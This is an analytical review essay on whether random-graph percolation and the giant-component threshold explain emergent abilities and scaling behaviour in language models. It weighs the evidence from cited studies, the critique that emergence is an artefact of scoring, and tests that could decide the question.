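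Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of the texts. Nobody knows which texts these are, and in the worst case they might all involve the same few skills. The number of ways to choose the faulty texts grows exponentially with the number of texts, but for any one choice, the probability that the faulty texts' edges concentrate on a few skills is exponentially small. If this probability shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, no such concentration exists anywhere in the graph. Erdős and Rényi balance the number of possible splits against the new edges in the same way when they argue for a single giant component.

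The condition that Arora and Goyal derive limits the error rate for most skills. If each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10 per cent of the texts, it implies that at least 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of at most 31 per cent. If the model fails on 5 per cent of the texts, that limit drops to about 16 per cent.

The guarantee for single skills can be extended to combinations of skills by joining the texts two at a time. This at most doubles the share of texts that contain a mistake, and each joined text uses k random pairs of skills. A tenfold scale-up halves the errors, which offsets the doubling, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. A second tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are around 10^32 ways to list eight of them,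 so a model trained on 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) cannot have seen most of these combinations.

None of this requires a giant component. The proof depends on the number of edges between sets, not on whether paths connect them, and the guarantees improve gradually as the error falls. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory assumes that skills mix randomly, and they illustrate it with a chatbot conversation but do not test it systematically.

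### Models that add a giant component

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) asks whether skills become connected. In its model, a learner acquires a skill from a text when that skill is the only unfamiliar one there, and each new skill may make more texts usable. In simulations of graphs with 20,000 skills and texts in total, the learned skills form a giant component once there are about 1.5 texts per skill. The component contains nearly all the skills as soon as it appears. This happens mainly because learning is a cascade, like the one that leaves a k-core, and so many skills are learned at once that they connect almost automatically.

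Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use the same learning rule for "concepts" and assume that the number of concepts is proportional to model size. From this they derive that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. They then build skills out of concepts, in 100 levels of 1,000 skills each. An edge joins two skills on the same level if the training texts connect them through enough different pairs of concepts and the model has all the prerequisites from the level below.

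Nayak and Varshney treat each level as an Erdős–Rényi graph, so a giant component appears when the edge probability passes 1/1,000. The component's share of the level's skills, y, solves the usual equation. A task that needs m skills from one level succeeds if paths connect all of them, and the probability of this is at least about y^m.

| Average degree c | Giant share y | Task with two skills | Task with seven skills |
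|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 63% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 88% | 65% |

The success rate thus starts even more gently than the giant share. Yet it looks like a step when Nayak and Varshney plot it against model size, probably because of their rule for edges. At the highest level, two skills need about 1,100 pairs of concepts between them to be joined by an edge, and the probability of reaching such a minimum goes from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of model sizes. The average degree is 1,000 times this probability, so it quickly exceeds the range shown in the table. The step therefore probably comes from the sharp threshold for having edges at all, with the giant component contributing little to its shape.

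The large-graph equation is also only approximate for 1,000 skills, because the critical window is wide in a graph that small.

Real tasks may need skills from many levels, which smooths the curve. If the levels fall into separate groups, performance rises, stays flat and rises again. Nayak and Varshney therefore suggest that a plateau may mean performance will rise again, but a plateau looks the same whether or not another rise follows. Their curves for abilities are numerical examples with chosen parameters, and they don't compare them with any model's measured accuracy. They also assume that a model that has seen skill A combined with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. Without this assumption, paths between skills would have no effect on performance.

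*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) makes the opposite assumption. It studies how much a language model can gain from machine-written text about a small set of documents. The vertices are V entities, and the documents state a relation between any two with probability λ/V. The language model memorises relations and infers nothing from them. The new text can state further relations, but essentially only between two entities in the giant component. The model can therefore learn at most about y² of all possible relations, or 63 per cent when λ is 2.

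In this model, the giant component sets a ceiling on accuracy, which approaches it along a smooth curve made up of several exponentials. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that such a curve fits measured accuracy on a reading test well. The fit supports the shape of the curve but is little evidence that the giant component sets the ceiling, since many other processes also level off smoothly.

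### Percolation in the data

Researchers have also used percolation to explain why the overall error of language models falls so smoothly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) represents possible data as sites on a high-dimensional lattice, each occupied at random. Neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. In six or more dimensions, an infinite tree is an accurate model of this process, so the mathematics is again close to that of a branching process.

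Below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, and *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) uses a cluster's size to measure how much the cluster helps prediction. Near the threshold, these sizes follow a power law. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) gives the exponent as 5/2, the same as for tree sizes in G(n,p) at an average degree of one. Above the threshold, one large connected cluster dominates the data, and a model has to approximate it.

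In these models, the control parameter is a property of the data and stays fixed during training. A language model therefore never crosses the threshold as it grows. Its scaling law comes from learning more clusters or approximating them more finely.

### Reasoning as a path through a network

*Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) describes a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a random walk through a network of concepts, from the question to the answer. Training rewards walks that reach the answer and makes their steps more probable. The paper uses a simplified network to study a transition in learning, and calls this network a "minimal, idealized representation" of reasoning in a real model.

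*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) develops the same picture and compares training at three scales, the smallest of which has no neural network. At each scale, the system first improves quickly while its solutions get shorter, then improves slowly while they get longer.

This process differs from the one Erdős and Rényi studied. Training strengthens some steps and suppresses the rest, so the effective network loses edges instead of gaining them. The transition is a change in which paths the walker takes, and no giant component has to form when it happens.

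It is also unclear whether reasoning networks are sparse, as both papers assume. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) builds networks from the written reasoning of real models by grouping similar sentences into vertices. About 10 per cent of the possible edges were present for a model trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and about 5 per cent for others. A random graph with n vertices passes its threshold when a share 1/n of the possible edges is present, so 5 per cent is above the threshold for any graph with more than 20 vertices. Every solution also starts from the vertex that represents the problem, so the networks were always connected and these measurements cannot show a giant component forming.

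*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reports an experiment on a full-size language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that comes closer to the setting of Lubana and colleagues. The model was given long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a hidden graph. Once the sequence passed a critical length, the model rapidly became better at choosing a next word that the graph allowed. Copying a word's neighbours from one or two earlier appearances did not account for this pattern of improvement.

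The cause is disputed. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a reply by Arditi attributes the whole change to induction heads, parts of the network that look up what followed a word earlier in the text. These heads would only need to collect statistics about neighbouring words, not represent the whole graph. So even when a graph underlies the data, performance can start to rise for reasons other than the graph's connectivity.

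### What rests on measurement and what on assumption

| Work | Vertices | Edges | Role of the giant component | Comparison with trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | entities and properties | pairs seen in training | marks the turn | the turn moves as predicted in one task, not in another |
| Arora and Goyal | skills and texts | skills a text requires | none | builds on measured scaling laws; no test of the skill graph |
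| Nayak and Varshney | skills on one level | pairs the model can combine | allows combinations of skills | numerical examples for abilities |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining* | entities | relations stated in the documents | limits what new text can add | a smooth curve fits test accuracy |
| *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* | concepts | reasoning steps | none at the transition | an idealised network stands in for the model's reasoning |

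Only Lubana and colleagues compared a predicted threshold shift with turning points in a trained network. Some later accounts are less cautious than they were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. Lubana and colleagues' experiments establish neither direction of this claim, because nobody observed such a graph inside the network.

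Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a more general criticism in 2023, arguing that sudden abilities are often a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring. Wei and colleagues had already warned about this effect.

Lubana and colleagues reply that sudden changes also occur in continuous measures, including the training error in their own runs. They add that the criticism assumes steady improvement on every token, which the curves for individual tasks contradict. They also object that partial credit can mislead. For the sum 10 + 11, one of the proposed scores rates the answers 22 and 11 as equally good, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

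The reply is strongest for the early phases, when the model learns the grammar and the verb rules. It is weaker for the later transition, the only one that percolation is meant to explain. There, training error drops only slightly, and the change in the share of correctly placed words is visible only on an enlarged plot.

Nayak and Varshney accept that scoring can produce apparent jumps, but maintain that the underlying ability to combine skills has a true phase transition. It does in their model, because they assume that paths between skills make it possible to combine them. Testing this in a real language model would require identifying its skills and the connections between them independently of its scores.

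## What would have to be true for the analogy to predict AI progress?

The giant-component theorem uses a single number, the average degree, to predict when a giant component appears and how fast it then grows. To forecast AI progress in the same way, one would need vertices to count, links that form nearly at random, a way to measure the average degree, and an ability that depends on the largest component.

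### From the theorem to a model

Researchers have proposed very different things as vertices. In Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, they are words. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, a vertex is a stretch of text between two points where the model has to choose how to continue. Other candidates are the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network's internal activity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders have worked on models with billions of parameters since 2024, but their known problems include duplicated features, features that split into several, and features that change with the random seed.

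The choice of vertices matters because it changes the average degree. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills with 750 random links between them. The average degree is 1.5, and the giant component holds 58 per cent of the skills. If each skill is divided into two finer ones and the same 750 links are spread randomly among them, the average degree is 0.75 and there is no giant component. If the two halves of each old skill also count as linked, the giant component again holds 58 per cent of the skills. The graph also needs many vertices, because with only a thousand the transition is too gradual to look like a threshold.

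Random links are hard to find even in ordinary language. *Emergence of Scale-Free Syntax Networks* (2007) rejected the Erdős–Rényi transition as a model of how networks of grammatical links between words develop. In a random graph the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so no word has far more links than average, but the real networks had hubs. The random graph also has many small components of different sizes, while the real networks consisted of one connected graph and isolated words. *Patterns in the English Language* (2014) compared the network of similar-sounding English words with networks of randomly assembled words. The random networks had a far smaller giant component and less than a tenth as many links.

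Links that are not random can still produce a giant component, but they move the threshold away from an average degree of one. Hubs can lower it, and if each vertex needs two links to join, smooth growth can become a true jump. A forecaster who wrongly assumed random links could therefore misjudge both where the transition happens and how abrupt it is.

Charts of AI progress usually plot performance against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the number of parameters or the release date, not against an average degree. Without the average degree, a flat stretch of performance could mean that the network is at 0.5, is at 0.95 or has no threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that talk of phase transitions stays qualitative until someone specifies how the system grows towards a limit and which quantity, called the order parameter,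 measures the new structure. In a random graph, the limit is n tending to infinity and the order parameter is the giant share.

Finally, the ability has to depend on the largest component. Performance on a task that needs only short chains of links can improve smoothly through the threshold, as the number of triangles in a random graph grows smoothly through it. A giant component could then form without a visible jump in performance.

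Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, measured a graph of this kind inside a small network while it learned to recognise digits. The vertices were neurons, linked if the correlation between their activity exceeded a cut-off. The average degree peaked after about 100 training steps, and a jump in susceptibility marked the appearance of a giant component. The choice of cut-off was arbitrary, but the peak occurred at the same time for values from 0.5 to 1.

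Liu and Wang compare this to the Erdős–Rényi transition, but the match is only approximate. At their transition, the largest component grew in proportion to the number of neurons, n. At an Erdős–Rényi threshold it would grow as n^(2/3), so their graph had probably already passed its threshold. Accuracy rose rapidly while the component was forming, as the analogy suggests. But in small networks the component later broke up, and accuracy kept rising.

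### One curve, two speeds

Suppose all four conditions hold. Performance could still look sudden or slow on a chart, depending on how quickly compute raises the average degree.

For the giant component to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the nodes, the average degree must rise from 1.005 to 1.386, a factor of 1.38. If the average degree grows in proportion to compute, this takes 1.38 times the compute. If it grows only as compute to the power 0.1, this takes 1.38^10, or about 25, times the compute.

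| Average degree grows in proportion to | Compute for a giant share of 1% to 50% | Distance on the chart, in powers of ten | Compute for 1% to 90% | Time for 1% to 50%, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute | 1.38 times | 0.14 | 2.5 times | 4 months |
| compute^0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.28 | 6.5 times | 8 months |
| compute^0.1 | 25 times | 1.4 | 11,400 times | 3.5 years |

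The first and third rows show the same continuous curve. On a chart that spans six powers of ten, the first row takes up about 2 per cent of the width and looks like a vertical line, while the third takes up nearly a quarter and looks like a slope.

The last column is only an illustration. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the computing power used for a single training run need not grow at that rate.

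No one has measured which row applies to a large model. Lubana and colleagues assume that edges grow in proportion to training steps, which corresponds to the first row. A lower power would be plausible if most new text repeated links the model already had.

### Do the jumps come from the scores?

In Wei and colleagues' 2022 plots, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose sharply at about 10^23.

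A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how smooth progress can produce such a curve. Suppose the probability p that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as

p = e^(−(N/k)^α),

where k is positive and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the model scores about p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the score from 3 to 17 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 brings the score to 59 per cent. (Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent.)

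"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested on GPT-3 whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A short test easily hides this, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on 100 questions nine times out of ten. The paper also examined the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both of which give no partial credit.

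Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers test too few large models. They themselves could query only four versions of GPT-3, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, is 26 times the size of the next, with 6.7 billion. Wei and colleagues note that compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters in most such families. Even the slow, 25-fold rise in the table could therefore fall between two neighbouring models.

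Later work found changes that remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two collections of exam questions, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only when the general training error fell below a certain level. This resembles the giant component's share of the vertices, whose slope also changes abruptly at a threshold without a jump in the share itself. But a change in slope can have many causes, and training error is not an average degree.

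*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. When the models added numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into two groups, even under a continuous score. This is evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation in this case, but it does not favour the Erdős–Rényi transition, because outside the critical window the giant component's share of vertices hardly varies from one large random graph to another. If the two groups stayed apart in larger and larger models, that would suggest a discontinuous transition, like the one in Potts-weighted graphs with q above 2.

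*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. Because the measures all come from the same model's output, a single change can affect all of them, so these breaks are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

Smooth scores also face a practical objection. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model that can almost do a task may be no more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. It adds that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth scores after the jumps were known, so it is unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict the jumps. A committee of the US House of Representatives had nevertheless written that the work of Wei and colleagues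 had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that researchers have not agreed on what evidence would be sufficient to show emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still contested.

The outcome would not settle whether the giant component is a good model. The giant component's share of the vertices itself grows smoothly, so a smooth rise in the score is compatible with the model. A steep rise would be weak evidence for it, because p^L can also rise steeply without any network.

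### Smooth totals and steep parts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) appeared. The rate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best score rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

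Three of the four measures of AI progress in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sped up when reasoning models arrived. Two straight lines fitted those three best, with a one-off jump between the lines and the second line two to three times as steep as the first. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

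This break is poor evidence of a connectivity threshold. Around the same time, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. These were changes in method, whereas a random graph crosses its threshold under a fixed rule for adding edges. The speedup also appears mainly in measures of mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically.

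Nor does a straight line rule out sudden changes in single abilities. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that a model with ability θ answers a given question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply the probability rises. The probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent as θ increases by about 4.4/a. Epoch AI set up the calculation so that 95 per cent of the values of a would lie within a factor of ten of the median. Among these questions, the steepest can therefore go from mostly wrong to mostly right over a hundredth of the range of ability that the flattest need, while θ rises at a constant rate.

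Averaging can hide true jumps. If 1,000 abilities each appeared overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years, about two would appear each week and their total would rise steadily. Lubana and colleagues saw this on a small scale when training error dropped more visibly on single tasks than in total, a difference they attributed to averaging. Abilities that developed gradually would also give a steady total, so the index cannot be used to distinguish sudden abilities from gradual ones.

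### How strong is the case?

The best argument for the analogy is that a giant component requires few assumptions. It appears in graphs with many degree distributions, in growing networks and under every bounded-size rule. Suppose a model gradually acquires links between things it knows, and can combine two of them only if a chain of links connects them. A threshold is then hard to avoid, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. Performance on tasks that need long chains would stay flat below the threshold and rise above it, so extrapolating from the flat part would fail to predict the rise. Lubana and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since the point where performance began to rise shifted as predicted in one of their tasks.

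Continuous growth can also have sudden consequences. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island. It replies that if people expect a large reward for reaching some level, they will spend more to get there, and the extra cost will offset much of the gain. But this reply is about economic value, and it does not rule out a sudden change in what a machine can do.

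One weakness of the analogy is that a random graph gets its giant component only once. At an average degree of 5, that component already holds 99.3 per cent of the vertices, so further edges can add almost nothing. For the analogy to explain a long series of new abilities, there would have to be a series of networks that reach their thresholds at different times. Nayak and Varshney assume such a series in their model rather than deriving it.

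Simpler explanations also exist for the same curves. An ability may combine several others that each improve smoothly, so its success rate rises steeply for the same reason as p^L. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls this multiplicative emergence. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* suggests that networks learn many units of knowledge gradually and in parallel, which would smooth out progress. Large jumps are also rare in technology generally. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress.

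The case against using the analogy to forecast AI progress is currently stronger than the case for it. The transition requires few assumptions, so a threshold is plausible if the network exists. But a forecast also requires knowing the network's vertices, links and current average degree, and researchers have not measured these in a large language model.

### Observations that could decide it

One test is to look for a quantity that diverges before the ability appears. In a nearly random graph, this would be the susceptibility (the average size of a random vertex's component), and its reciprocal should reach zero where performance starts to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation has no such quantity, because p keeps rising. Liu and Wang found a jump in susceptibility, but they identified it in completed training runs and did not use earlier values to predict it.

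How much warning this gives depends on how compute raises the average degree. Suppose a forecaster measures component sizes when compute is still 4.3 times below the level needed for the transition. If the average degree grows as compute to the power 0.1, it is already 0.86 at that point, and a random vertex's component has about seven members on average. If the average degree grows in proportion to compute, it is only 0.23, and the average component size for a random vertex is 1.3, so the forecaster would see little sign of the transition.

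A second test compares systems of different sizes. In G(n,p), having eight times as many vertices makes the critical window half as wide in average degree. Networks with strong hubs follow a different rule, but one can calculate it beforehand from the degrees. In Liu and Wang's experiments, the transition gradually faded as the networks grew, whereas the theorem predicts that it should sharpen.

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) shows how such a comparison can work. It varied the spread of a network's initial random weights and found that the susceptibility peaked closer to the predicted critical value in wider networks. But developers choose the initial weights before training, so a model does not cross this critical point as it learns. Wider networks also trained successfully over a larger range of initial settings.

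The most demanding test is to predict a threshold in advance, and researchers can already do this for some abilities without using a random graph. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives weaker models extra training on a task to estimate when stronger models will begin to succeed without that training. On MMLU, a broad exam, its predictions worked using models trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability required. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 3.9 times less, and on two other tasks it was only about two times less.

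Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small transformers would learn to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what had followed the same token earlier. The ability requires a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one, and Howe used the formation of this head as the signal. In 30 training runs, the head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the training. Without changing the forecasting rule further, Howe then tested it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs on the first and 9 of 10 on the second.

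These successes mean that an accurate forecast would not by itself confirm the analogy. The forecast would have to come from the measured links. Researchers could estimate the degrees in small models, calculate where larger models should cross the threshold, and publish that prediction before training them.

Howe's work also shows why such a test needs controls. In another artificial language, the previous-token head was useful for a different purpose, so it formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made the ability impossible to learn. Each was a false alarm. Combining the head with an early sign in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

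To test whether the giant component causes the ability, researchers could train a control model on data that link things only within small, separate groups. With groups of twenty, the average degree can rise to three while no component has more than twenty vertices. If the ability still appeared at the same average degree as it does without this restriction, the giant component could not be its cause.
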